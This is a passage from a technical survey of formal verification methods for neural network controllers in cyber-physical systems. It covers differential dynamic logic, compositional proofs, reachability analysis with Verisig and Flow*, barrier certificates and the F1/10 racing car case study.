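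In both older methods, the robot decides which controller runs next, so a controller only has to end inside the region of one suitable successor. For the racing car, the track determines which controller runs next, so each controller has to end inside the region of every possible successor. The older methods also select the controller from the state itself and have no counterpart to a predictor that can be wrong. Finally, the sums-of-squares computation needs polynomials of modest size, and a network that takes 21 laser rays as input doesn't yield them.

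### A logic for programs that contain motion

André Platzer's *differential dynamic logic* extends Hoare's approach to differential equations. Its programs have assignments, tests, choices, sequences and loops, as well as the statement x′ = f(x) & Q, which lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time as long as Q holds. The formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩ψ means that it holds after at least one run. A Hoare triple {P} α {ψ} becomes P → [α]ψ.

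Since the motion may stop after any length of time, "after every run" includes every instant along the way. The formula [x′ = f(x)] Safe therefore means that the system is safe throughout its motion, which a triple about the end state can't express. If only one motion is possible from each start, a single formula can express both arrival and safety on the way: Pre → ⟨x′ = f(x) & Safe⟩ Post. This means that a system starting in Pre reaches Post at some time and stays in Safe until then. The ban on early jumps would need an additional clause.

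Hoare's rules carry over. To prove [α; β]ψ, one proves [α][β]ψ, and for a choice between α and β, one proves both [α]ψ and [β]ψ. Differential equations have their own rules, which often avoid solving the equation. For the system x′ = −x + x³, take the condition x² ≤ 0.81 as both precondition and postcondition. The rate of change of x² is 2x·x′ = −2x²(1 − x²), which is about −0.31 at the boundary x² = 0.81. Since this is negative, no motion can cross the boundary outwards, so if the condition holds at the start, it holds forever.

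Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, illustrate the logic with adaptive cruise control. A car follows another one that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, v the rate at which the gap changes, a the follower's acceleration and c a clock. The safety claim is

start → [(control; c := 0; (p′ = v, v′ = −a, c′ = 1 & c ≤ T))*] p > 0

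where the star means any number of repetitions. The controller sets a, the cars move for at most T seconds, and the cycle starts again. The claim covers trips of any length. Here, "control" is not yet a network. It is an *envelope*, a list of permitted choices: the follower may always brake fully, and it may coast or choose another acceleration if certain conditions on the state hold. Engineers can prove the claim for such an envelope in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, but the logic's proof rules were never meant for the numbers inside a network.

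### Dividing by component

When the network's numbers make the proof difficult, one remedy is to keep them out of the part about the physics. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposes doing this with *assume-guarantee reasoning*. One proof shows that part of the system satisfies a property P as long as an assumption A holds, and another shows that the rest of the system satisfies A. Together, they establish that the whole system satisfies P. Each proof can use a tool suited to its part of the system.

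Păsăreanu and colleagues use the example of an emergency braking system in which a network classifies camera images. Property P requires the car to stop within 3 seconds whenever the traffic light is red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle requires the car to stop within 3 seconds whenever the network *reports* red. The contract for the network has to link the report to the actual light, which is the difficult part because nobody has a formula for "an image of a red light". The researchers group training images that lie close together and share a label. For a group with centre c and radius r, they then use a network verifier to try to prove that the network gives every image within r of c the same label as c.

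In an experiment on the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which take a few numbers as input instead of an image, they proved 125 regions completely safe and another 52 safe against particular wrong labels. The contract does not cover inputs outside such regions. In the braking example, P follows only for red lights whose images fall inside a proven region, and the 2018 paper does not establish how many do.

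#### Deriving the network's contract from a proven controller

Teuber and colleagues obtain the contract from an existing proof. They start with an envelope that someone has proved safe in differential dynamic logic, such as the one for cruise control. An algorithm turns the envelope into a formula that defines which new accelerations it permits in each state. The envelope's safety proof also contains a loop invariant. They then need to check only that the envelope permits the network's output in every state satisfying the invariant. If it does, a theorem shows that the envelope's guarantee also holds for the network, for an unlimited time.

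The resulting formulas contain products of variables, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' tool approximates each formula with linear pieces, passes these to an existing verifier, and checks any apparent violation exactly.

Their largest test used networks for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft. Each network had 270 neurons and covered one previous advisory to the pilot. The researchers considered intruders in level flight and left out the advisory that there is no conflict. The tool proved two of the eight networks safe, in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and the tool listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of violations for each. In one case, the network reverses an earlier advisory from a climb to a descent, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. A different controller, which steers an airship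 in gusty wind, performed very well on average in trials, but the researchers then proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space.

This approach works where control theorists have already found a safe envelope. A network that violates the envelope isn't always dangerous, since the envelope may forbid some safe actions.

#### One formula for the division

Daggitt and colleagues write the division by component as a single formula. N is the network, S the conventional software around it, W the model of the physical world and Φ the safety property of the whole system. The aim is to prove Φ(W(S(N))). One looks for a property ψ of the network and proves

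ψ(N) and, for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

A network verifier proves the left half. The right half doesn't mention N, so a person can prove it in an *interactive theorem prover*, a program that checks each step of a proof that its user constructs. This proof covers every function f, so it remains valid when the network is retrained, and only ψ needs to be checked again. The mode method, by contrast, has to compute the reachable sets again for each new network.

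For the car in the crosswind, ψ is the property given earlier: |u − (s₀ − 2s₁)| < 1.25 for sensor readings within ±3.25, where u is the network's output, s₀ the previous reading and s₁ the current one. A short calculation shows where these numbers come from. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be three successive positions. In each step, the car moves by its velocity plus the wind. From one step to the next, the velocity changes by u and the wind by some w of at most 1 in size, so

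p₂ − p₁ = (p₁ − p₀) + u + w.

By ψ, u = s₀ − 2s₁ + d with |d| < 1.25. Substituting this gives

p₂ = (s₀ − p₀) − 2(s₁ − p₁) + d + w.

The brackets are sensor errors, each at most 0.25 in size. Hence |p₂| is less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3. The next sensor reading is then within 3.25, so ψ applies again, and the same argument holds at every later step. To keep the car within 3 units of the centre, the designer can allow the network exactly 1.25, which is what remains of the 3 units after subtracting the wind and sensor terms. The velocity and the wind themselves have dropped out of the calculation, so a statement about two readings and one output is enough.

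#### Joining the halves by machine

The two halves of the proof come from different programs, so the property that the network verifier checked might not be quite the one that the physics proof assumes. According to Daggitt and colleagues, Teuber and co-authors joined their two proofs by hand. Daggitt and colleagues instead use Vehicle, a small language in which an engineer writes ψ once. Vehicle translates ψ into a training objective for the network, queries for the network verifier Marabou, and a statement for a theorem prover (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL or Imandra).

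The prover does not represent the network. Earlier attempts to represent trained networks inside provers scaled poorly and supported only three kinds of operation, while PyTorch, a common machine learning library, has about 3,500. The prover therefore takes ψ(N) as an assumption and relies on Marabou and Vehicle being correct. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can also check that the network file has not changed since Marabou verified it. The joining is automatic, but an error in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation would still go unnoticed.

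Their main case is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. A network reads the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose D. After a single dose, the concentration at time t is

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where V is the blood volume and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration rises to a peak at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The safety property Φ is that the total concentration from all doses never exceeds a limit, no matter how many doses the patient receives.

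The property ψ holds when the concentration at the moment of dosing plus the peak of the new dose is within the limit. If kₐ = 3.5 and kₑ = 4.5, the peak is about 0.32·D/V, so ψ puts a ceiling on D. The proof is by induction over doses and requires the interval between doses to be at least as long as the time to the peak. All earlier doses are then already declining when the device gives a new one, so their combined contribution can only fall. The total therefore can't exceed its value at that moment plus the new peak, and ψ keeps this sum within the limit.

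Daggitt and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, verified ψ with Marabou and completed the induction in about 1,200 lines of Rocq. They believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a neural controller keeps a continuous system safe for unlimited time. The model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume of blood, and the training data were simulated, so the result shows that the method works but provides little evidence yet about patients. The physics is also unusually favorable, because a dose peaks once and then fades, which made ψ easy to find.

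### Dividing each control step in half

An inductive invariant has to survive one control step, in which the network computes an action and the environment responds to it. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, split this step in the middle. They introduce a *bridge predicate*, a condition that holds after the network has run and before the environment moves, and check

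- (invariant and network step) ⇒ bridge,
- (bridge and environment step) ⇒ invariant in the next state.

This is Hoare's sequencing rule applied within a single control step. A network verifier can check the line about the network, and a general solver for logical formulas can check the line about the environment.

The bridge has to record which action goes with which state. Zhou and Tripakis show this with a counter s that should run through 0, 1, 2 and 3 and then return to 0. The network outputs −1 to add one and 1 to reset. The bridge "the output is −1 or 1" is too weak because it allows an output of −1 at s = 3, which would take the counter to 4. A bridge that works is "s is 0, 1 or 2 and the output is −1, or s is 3 and the output is 1". The interval tool in the toy car example lost precision because it also failed to record which action went with which state.

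The algorithm finds the bridge automatically. It starts with the whole candidate invariant as one box and computes bounds on the network's output for all states in that box. If the solver proves that every next state is also in the candidate invariant, the box needs no further checking. If it proves that every next state lies outside, the candidate is not an invariant. Otherwise, the algorithm halves the box along each axis and repeats the check on the pieces.

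Zhou and Tripakis tested this on an object that a network steers through a two-dimensional maze. They compared it with running the solver Z3 on the undivided formula.

| Network (two layers) | Undivided check | With a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 32 neurons each | 52 seconds | 0.73 seconds |
| 48 neurons each | 410 seconds | 0.52 seconds |
| 56 neurons each | 1,204 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| 64 neurons each | over one hour | 0.76 seconds |
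| 1,024 neurons each | over one hour | 1.94 seconds |

With random disturbances added to the motion, the largest network took 5.23 seconds. Much of the gain comes from using a specialised network tool, which is not possible with the undivided formula. Tools that compute reachable sets are also fast on this maze. One covered 50 steps with the largest network in a few seconds, though such tools failed in other instances because their sets grew too large. The invariant's advantage is that it covers all future steps.

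The method needs a candidate invariant. A simple rectangle worked in the maze, but the obvious box did not work for the racing car on a straight. The number of pieces may also become a problem, since halving a box along every axis gives 4 pieces in the maze but 16 for a car with four state variables. The object in the maze moves in discrete steps, and the proof doesn't cover the moments between them. The proof also shows only that the object stays in the safe region, whereas the mode condition requires it to reach the goal.

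### Dividing the network by layers

CoVeNN (2025) divides the network itself. It proves that the outputs of one group of layers satisfy an assumption, then verifies the next group under that assumption. This helps with networks that are too large to analyse in one piece, but the result covers only the network's inputs and outputs, so a closed-loop proof must still account for the physics separately.

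## How one mode is checked by computing reachable sets

Ivanov and colleagues used two programs to prove the mode conditions for the racing car. Verisig rewrites the neural networks as differential equations, and Flow*, a tool for hybrid automata, computes an overapproximation of the states the combined system can reach.

### From a neuron to a differential equation

Flow* accepts differential equations and jumps, but not neural networks. Verisig therefore has to express each neuron as a motion. It works for neurons with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid

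σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The derivative of σ is e⁻ˣ/(1 + e⁻ˣ)². Since 1 − σ(x) = e⁻ˣ/(1 + e⁻ˣ), this derivative equals σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which contains no exponential.

Ivanov and colleagues then introduce an artificial time t and define g(t) = σ(tx) for a fixed input x. By the chain rule,

g′(t) = x · g(t) · (1 − g(t)), with g(0) = σ(0) = ½ and g(1) = σ(x).

Starting g at ½ and following this equation for one unit of time gives the neuron's output. For x = 2, g first rises at a rate of 0.5 and ends at σ(2) ≈ 0.881. The racing car's networks use the hyperbolic tangent, which works the same way with g′ = x(1 − g²) and g(0) = 0.

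The automaton computes all the neurons in a layer in parallel, with one variable for each neuron's weighted input and one for its value g. When the clock reaches 1, the automaton jumps to the next layer. The jump multiplies the values by the new layer's weights and adds the offsets to get the new inputs, then resets the values to ½ and the clock to 0. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes a hybrid automaton with L + 1 modes and 2N variables, plus the clock and the output.

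Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has inputs y₁ between 2 and 3 and y₂ between 1 and 2, and the output

u = 3σ(0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2).

All weights are positive, so u increases with each input and ranges from 8σ(0.9) ≈ 5.69 at the smallest inputs to 3σ(1.4) + 5σ(1.5) ≈ 6.49 at the largest. The translation adds no error, so the automaton's output variable has exactly this range. Any overapproximation arises later, when Flow* computes the reachable set.

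Verisig connects this automaton to the model of the car to form a closed loop. At each control update, the car's state stays fixed while the network's modes run, because time in those modes is used only to compute the network's output. The car then moves for a tenth of a second with the resulting steering angle. The laser readings are also computed by formulas. For a ray that hits a straight wall, the reading is the car's distance from the wall divided by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the perpendicular to the wall.

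### Taylor models

Flow* encloses the reachable states with *Taylor models*. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval, the *remainder*, which covers everything the polynomial misses. The toy car from the first section shows why this helps. Suppose that its controller is a single neuron, u = −tanh(x/2), and that it starts at an offset x₀ between −0.2 and 0.2. In this range, tanh(x₀/2) differs from x₀/2 by at most 0.2³/24, or about 0.00034. The next offset is therefore

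x₀ − tanh(x₀/2) = 0.5x₀ + r, with |r| ≤ 0.00034,

which lies within ±0.1004. The interval tool would give about ±0.30. The Taylor model is tighter because the term 0.5x₀ keeps each correction tied to its offset. After another step it is 0.25x₀ plus a remainder of at most 0.00022, so the range has shrunk to ±0.0503.

Flow* encloses the solutions of a differential equation in short time steps. In each step, it approximates the solution by a polynomial in time and the starting values, up to a chosen degree, and adds a trial remainder, an interval meant to bound the error. The polynomial and remainder together form an enclosure. Flow* substitutes this enclosure into the integral form of the equation and checks that the result lies inside the enclosure. If it does, the enclosure contains the true solutions. Otherwise, Flow* needs a larger remainder or a shorter step. The chain of enclosures, called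 a *flowpipe*, covers every instant of the motion, including the time between control updates, as the mode condition requires.

Terms above the chosen degree go into the remainder. Over many steps and layers, the remainder can outgrow the polynomial, and the Taylor model then loses precision much as an interval does. In the Verisig paper, Ivanov and colleagues wrote that none of their experiments showed large approximation errors. By 2021, after working with the car's LiDAR and longer manoeuvres, Ivanov and colleagues warned that the error can grow quickly over time.

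In tests by Ivanov and colleagues, Verisig's running time grew linearly with the number of layers, since each extra layer only adds one more mode of the same kind. They compared Verisig with a method that replaces each sigmoid by about a hundred straight pieces and passes the problem to an integer-programming solver. The networks had 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer. They set both methods to a similar precision and tested the network alone, without a plant. The solver was faster on small networks and on large ones with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers.

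### Arrival as a safety question

A reachability tool can show only that no reachable state is forbidden, but the mode condition also requires the car to reach the post-region. Ivanov and colleagues therefore set a time limit T and treat late arrival as a safety violation. In effect, the model has a clock, and a state is forbidden if the clock has reached T and the car has not yet arrived. If the computed set contains no such state, the car reaches the post-region within T from every starting state.

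The time limit T must be long enough for the starting state that takes longest to reach the post-region. Suppose a car crosses a 5-metre segment at a constant speed between 2.0 and 2.4 metres per second. It arrives after 2.08 to 2.5 seconds, so the check succeeds with T = 2.5 and fails with T = 2.4, even though the car always arrives. The check also fails if any part of the computed set crosses the end of the segment outside the post-region.

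### Why a discrete output splits the computation

One Taylor model can describe the steering angle over a whole set of states because the angle varies smoothly with the state, but the predicted mode jumps from one label to another. Suppose that, over the current set of states, the predictor's score for "straight" lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its score for "right turn" between 0.5 and 0.7. Either label may have the higher score, and each one selects a different network. Verisig models each label as a separate mode of the automaton, so Flow* has to follow two branches. Each branch may split again at the next update, and the proof succeeds only if every branch reaches the post-region safely.

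Ivanov and colleagues met this problem with a simulated quadrotor, a drone with six state variables. A network with two layers of 20 neurons selects one of eight combinations of pitch, roll and thrust at each step. Over 30 steps there are 8³⁰ possible sequences, about 10²⁷, but the tool only has to follow those that can occur from the computed sets. The team divided the starting positions into 16 squares with sides of 2.5 centimetres and proved for each that the drone stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path. Each proof took between 11 and 59 minutes, and all 16 took seven and a half hours in total. Because the future depends only on the current state, the team suggested skipping any state that an earlier branch had covered, but left this for later work.

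### Splitting the starting set

Smaller starting sets make both problems easier, because the controller behaves more uniformly on a small set and the set is less likely to contain states that receive different labels. The toy car with its original controller, u = −0.5x, analyzed with the simple interval tool, is an example. The car's true range after one step is ±0.10.

| Pieces | Width of each piece | Computed range after one step |
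|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | ±0.300 |
| 2 | 0.20 | ±0.200 |
| 4 | 0.10 | ±0.150 |
| 8 | 0.05 | ±0.125 |

Halving the size of the pieces halves the excess. The extra computation is modest with one state variable, but eight pieces along every axis make 64 boxes in two dimensions, 4,096 in four and 262,144 in six. The boxes are independent, so many processors can check them in parallel. An engineer can also leave some axes undivided. For the racing car, Ivanov and colleagues split only the two position coordinates.

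The pieces also need not be equally wide. In the Mountain Car problem, a standard test for reinforcement learning, an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The state variables are the car's position and velocity. Ivanov and colleagues trained a controller with two layers of 16 neurons and set out to prove that the car reaches the top with a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. The network's first actions differ greatly across this range, which made the error too large for a single computation, so they split the range into 13 intervals, from 0.005 to 0.03 wide.

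Twelve of the proofs succeeded, covering up to 112 steps and taking between 8 and 24 minutes each. The proof for starts between −0.6 and −0.59 failed. A simulation from −0.6 then earned a reward of only 88, so the property is false at that end of the range. Ivanov and colleagues suspected that training had included few starts there and proposed adding more.

### Checking the switches

Once the mode conditions hold, only the corner check described earlier is needed to verify the switching condition. Checking the corners is enough because each inequality of the next pre-region sets an upper limit on a linear function, and a linear function on a *polytope* (a bounded region with flat sides and no dents) takes its largest value at a corner.

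The 90-degree right turn provides an example. Ivanov and colleagues give a post-region in which the car's position satisfies 8 ≤ x ≤ 8.24 and 5.67 ≤ y ≤ 5.75, in metres. In the next segment, p is the distance from the left wall and s the distance from the start. The pre-region for these is 0.75 ≤ p ≤ 0.83 and 0 ≤ s ≤ 0.24. The two boxes correspond under the change of coordinates

p = 6.5 − y, s = x − 8,

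which is a quarter turn followed by a shift.

| Vertex of the post-region (x, y) | Position in the next segment (p, s) | In the pre-region? |
|---|---|---|
| (8.00, 5.67) | (0.83, 0.00) | yes |
| (8.24, 5.67) | (0.83, 0.24) | yes |
| (8.00, 5.75) | (0.75, 0.00) | yes |
| (8.24, 5.75) | (0.75, 0.24) | yes |

All four vertices land on corners of the pre-region, so the check passes with no margin. If the post-region extended to y = 5.78, two vertices would land at p = 0.72 and violate p ≥ 0.75 by 3 centimetres. A failed check shows which inequality is violated and by how much. The full check also includes heading and speed. For polytopes with many vertices, linear programming can find the largest value of each function without listing every vertex.

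### Certificates instead of reachable sets

A certificate assigns a number V(x) to every state and, like an invariant, needs a check of only one control step. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use three conditions, with constants α > β and ε > 0:

- V(x) ≤ β for every initial state x;
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x;
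- from every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, the next state has a value at least ε lower.

If a system starts where V is at or below β, V can only decrease until the system reaches the goal, so the system can't enter an unsafe state. If V also has a lower bound, it can't decrease forever, and the system must reach the goal. A proof that a program loop finishes uses the same reasoning, with a decreasing whole number in place of V. Systems with random disturbances can use a weaker certificate, the supermartingale, whose value only has to fall on average.

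Mandal and colleagues represent V as another neural network and train it together with the controller. Whenever training appears to have succeeded, the network verifier Marabou searches for a state that violates a condition. If it finds one, they add nearby states to the training data and repeat the process.

The researchers' test case is a spacecraft that docks with another. The state is two position coordinates and two velocities, and two thrusters provide up to 1 newton each. The speed limit falls as the craft gets closer. In simulations, ordinarily trained controllers docked easily but had trouble obeying the speed limit. With two layers of 32 neurons, the craft docked in all 4,000 trials but was safe in only 5% of them. With two layers of 64 neurons, it was always safe. For the proofs, the researchers chose a smaller controller with two layers of 20 neurons and a certificate with two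 layers of 30.

#### A sequence of certificates

A standard certificate succeeded in one of five attempts, and only for starting positions within 1 metre of the other craft along each axis. Fixing V's values by hand in the goal and unsafe regions, which left the network less to learn, improved the results. With a 12-hour limit, this worked for starts up to 3 metres away, though in only two of five attempts at that distance.

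A sequence of trained controllers, each with its own certificate, covers more distant starts. One controller handles the final approach. The next one trained starts from farther away, and its goal is the region where the earlier certificate already guarantees docking. Each new stage extends this region outward. The handoff is safe by construction because each stage ends only where the guarantee of the controller that takes over applies, as the switching condition requires. The sequence is built backwards from the final goal, as in older robotics methods for chaining controllers.

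Five stages covered starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis. They took about 5.7 hours in total, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage. If the last stage had taken its average time, the total would have been 7.7 hours.

The certificates guarantee arrival only within a very loose time limit. The required decrease ε was 10⁻⁷ and β was 1, so a certificate that never fell below 0 would guarantee docking only within ten million steps. In simulation, the larger networks docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. A reachable-set proof with a time limit gives a much more useful deadline. The certificates also cover only the states at the control steps and use the standard linear approximation of orbital motion.

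### Working from both ends

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shortens the forward reachable-set computation by also working backwards from the goal. To prove that the system reaches the goal, FABRIC computes a forward overapproximation for F steps and, for the remaining B steps, a set of states from which every possible motion ends in the goal. If the forward set lies inside the backward set, the system reaches the goal.

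The backward set has to be an *underapproximation*, which may leave out suitable states but contains no unsuitable ones, because an overapproximation could include a state that misses the goal. One of the new algorithms finds an underapproximation by sampling states. It uses a forward computation to select the samples that land in the target, fits a large box among them, and then checks the whole box with another forward computation.

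For safety, the backward set must instead contain every state from which some motion could enter the forbidden region, so an overapproximation is correct. The system is safe if no forward set intersects the forbidden region and the last forward set doesn't intersect any backward set.

The ARCH competition, where developers compare verification tools on shared benchmarks, has a category for neural network controllers. Akinwande and colleagues took their test problems from this competition. The table gives the times for their largest controllers, which have twice as many neurons as the competition's.

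| Problem | State variables | Steps | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, arrival | FABRIC, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 4 | 20 | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Simplified car (Unicycle) | 4 | 50 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Aircraft orientation (Attitude) | 6 | 10 | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

One forward run proves both properties, whereas FABRIC needs a run for each. For the simplified car, FABRIC's two runs together are 3.7 times faster than the single forward run. For the aircraft, they take about twice as long as forward analysis alone, and for the easy cart problem the backward analysis doesn't help. The aircraft's forward analysis took two hours for only ten steps, so long horizons remain slow to analyze even with a method that Akinwande and colleagues regard as the state of the art in its class. Methods in this class encode the network and the dynamics as integer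 programs, which is precise but slow. Tools that propagate sets, like Flow*, usually handle more state variables with less precision.

Fast network verifiers such as CROWN, which bounds a network's outputs by linear functions of its inputs, can help with part of the work. Its extension β-CROWN is part of the verifier α,β-CROWN. DRIP, an earlier method for computing backward reachable sets, used CROWN and worked well when the system's dynamics were linear. Akinwande and colleagues could not apply DRIP directly to nonlinear dynamics, so they enclosed the dynamics in polyhedra and kept DRIP's idea of repeatedly shrinking the region under analysis. For the aircraft, this shrinking made the backward overapproximation about 200 times smaller.

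### When the check fails, and when to trust it

If a computed set touches a wall, simulation can confirm a real violation, as it did for Mountain Car, but can't rule one out. If simulation finds no violation, the engineer can split the starting set further, raise the degree of the polynomials, choose other regions or retrain the controller. A computation that runs out of time is also inconclusive, as is a failed search for a certificate, because another certificate might exist.

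More computing time can't resolve every case, because reachability is undecidable for nonlinear hybrid systems in general. Ivanov and colleagues proved that reachability is decidable for a sigmoid network on its own if it has one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the weights and input ranges. For deeper sigmoid networks, it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem about exponentials, is true. Even where reachability is decidable, computing it may take too long to be practical.

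A successful check is reliable only if the software that performed it is correct. A proof on paper shows that Verisig's automaton matches the network, but a bug in the translation program could still produce the wrong automaton. Flow* must also be correct. A sound tool must round the ends of its intervals outward, so that numerical errors enlarge the computed set instead of cutting off reachable states. The formulas also use exact real numbers, while the machine's own computer rounds every result as it runs the network.

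When an optimisation solver runs out of time, Akinwande and colleagues use the bound it has proved rather than the best value it has found, so stopping early makes the set larger but still valid. They also check their backward underapproximations with a separate forward computation, which an earlier tool, BURNS, does not do.

The spacecraft certificates leave less room for numerical error. Mandal and colleagues used Marabou with the solver Gurobi. Their proof requires a decrease of 10⁻⁷, but Gurobi by default accepts constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶, which is ten times larger. They trained for a decrease of 10⁻⁴, which should leave some margin in practice, but they verified only the decrease of 10⁻⁷.

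## The racing car study: what was verified and at what cost

The first attempt to verify the racing car, a 2019 study by Ivanov and colleagues, covered seven seconds of simulated driving in a hallway with a single 90-degree right turn. The car could start anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide range in the middle of the hallway and had time to reach full speed before the corner. The researchers set out to prove that it never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall.

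The team trained 16 controllers with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Each controller had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons and read 21, 41 or 61 laser rays. The team cut the starting range into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide to limit the error, and used pieces of 0.2 or 0.1 centimetres if the proof failed. They abandoned a controller if the proof for the smallest pieces was still unfinished after ten hours.

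| Rays | Training algorithm | Controllers | Verified | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | DDPG | 6 | 2 | 1.1 hours |
| 21 | TD3 | 6 | 5 | 1.0 to 2.4 hours |
| 41 | TD3 | 2 | 1, apart from 2 of its 100 pieces | 3.3 hours |
| 61 | TD3 | 2 | 0 | – |

Multiplying these times by the number of pieces gives 42 to 115 hours of computing for each verified 21-ray controller, and about 330 hours for the one with 41 rays. Larger networks were not always harder to verify. The quickest proof was for a controller with 128 neurons per layer, while one with 64 could not be verified. Ivanov and colleagues concluded that a large network that responds smoothly may be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one.

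These proofs do not cover a second corner or a left turn. Two years later, Ivanov and colleagues presented a proof at the embedded software conference EMSOFT 2021 for tracks of any length that combine five kinds of segment in any order.

### The car's speed and slip angle

The 2021 model takes its dynamics from the earlier study. Besides the bicycle model's equations for position and heading, it has one for the speed v:

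v′ = −cₐ·v + cₐ·cₘ·(a − cₕ)

where a is the throttle. The constants are cₐ = 1.633 for the car's acceleration, cₘ = 0.2 for the motor and cₕ = 4 for hysteresis, which acts here as the throttle level below which the motor gives no drive. The throttle stays at 16.

Under this equation, the car's top speed is v = cₘ·(a − cₕ) = 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 metres per second. If the car starts from a standstill, the gap to this speed shrinks in proportion to e^(−1.633t), so the car reaches 2.38 metres per second after three seconds. The proof therefore covers speeds far below the 40 miles per hour, or about 18 metres per second, that the physical F1/10 car can reach.

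The equations also leave out the slip angle, the difference between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. The fuller bicycle model's formula for it contains an inverse tangent, which most verification tools for hybrid systems don't support. In the 2019 study, Ivanov and colleagues set the slip angle to zero and found that this did not make the model's predictions significantly worse. At the study's steering limit of 15 degrees, the omitted formula gives a slip of 7.6 degrees (calculated for this report), so the simplification matters most in tight turns.

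### What the laser scanner contributes

The 21 rays are spaced 11.5 degrees apart, from 115 degrees left of the car's heading to 115 degrees right. The model adds no measurement noise to their readings.

Even with perfect readings, a small uncertainty about the car's heading can produce a large uncertainty in some of the network's inputs. If the car is in the middle of a 1.5-metre-wide track and parallel to the walls, the ray 11.5 degrees to one side of straight ahead meets the wall after 0.75/sin 11.5° = 3.76 metres. If the car turns by 0.36 degrees, reducing that ray's angle with the wall to 11.14 degrees, the reading becomes 3.88 metres. The same turn changes the reading at 92 degrees, where the ray meets the wall almost squarely, by less than a millimetre.

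Corners add a different kind of uncertainty, because a ray that passes just inside a corner hits one wall and a ray that passes just outside hits another. If a corner is 2 metres away and the car's position is uncertain by 8 centimetres across the line of sight, the direction of the corner varies by 2.3 degrees. With rays 11.5 degrees apart, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that a ray falls within that range and may hit either wall. A full scan has rays a quarter of a degree apart, so about nine would always fall within it. If the position is uncertain by only half a centimetre, the range shrinks to 0.14 degrees, which is why the verification used such small pieces.

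The 5-metre range also lets a verifier analyse the segment a car is in without knowing what comes next. The inner corner of the 90-degree right turn lies 5 metres beyond the start of its segment, so a car that has not yet entered that segment is too far away to detect the turn. Its scans depend only on the segment it is in.

### The mode predictor and its mistakes

The mode predictor consists of six networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The *new-mode network* guesses which kind of segment the car is entering. The other five are *exit detectors*, one for each mode, which output 1 if the car appears to have left that mode and 0 if not. At control step k, the predictor takes the scan oₖ and sets the predicted mode qₖ as follows:

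- If the exit detector for the previous prediction qₖ₋₁ outputs 0, then qₖ = qₖ₋₁.
- If it outputs 1, then qₖ is the new-mode network's guess from oₖ.

To train the detectors, Ivanov and colleagues divided each segment into its first 50 centimetres and the rest. The detector for right turns, for example, was trained to output 0 on scans from anywhere in a right turn and 1 on scans from the first 50 centimetres of any other kind of segment. This training lets the predictor recover from errors. If the new-mode network wrongly predicts a left turn, the left-turn detector should indicate at the next step that the car is not in one, and the new-mode network then makes another prediction.

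Some mistakes make no difference to the steering. The team trained only two steering networks, one for the 90-degree right turn and one for the 120-degree right turn. The first also drives the straights, because it keeps the car near the middle of the track. For left turns, the car feeds a mirror image of the scan to the matching right-turn network and reverses the sign of the steering angle. A car that mistakes the start of a 90-degree right turn for a straight therefore uses the correct network anyway. (The paper's main text gives the LiDAR steering networks 64 neurons per layer, while its appendix gives 32.)

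If the predictor mistakes a sharp turn for a straight, it selects the wrong network. In the team's simulations, it sometimes predicted the wrong mode while the car was far from a turn, then switched to the right one as the car approached. The proof covers such errors because Verisig follows whichever network the predictor selects.

The published results have one row for each kind of turn. They don't separately list the predictions the car may carry over from the previous segment, so they don't show which prediction each proof started from.

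### How large the verified regions are

All five modes share the same pre-region because any segment may follow any other. Ivanov and colleagues used an algorithm to find it from simulated drives. They did the same for the simpler state-feedback car, whose controller receives the car's heading and distances to the corners instead of a scan, and whose predictor is always right.

| Quantity at the start of a segment | LiDAR car | State-feedback car |
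|---|---|---|
| Distance from the left wall | 0.75 to 0.83 m | 0.60 to 0.90 m |
| Distance past the start line | 0 to 0.24 m | 0 to 0.24 m |
| Heading relative to the track | 0.24° right to 0.11° left | 0.29° right to 0.29° left |
| Speed | exactly 2.4 m/s | exactly 2.4 m/s |

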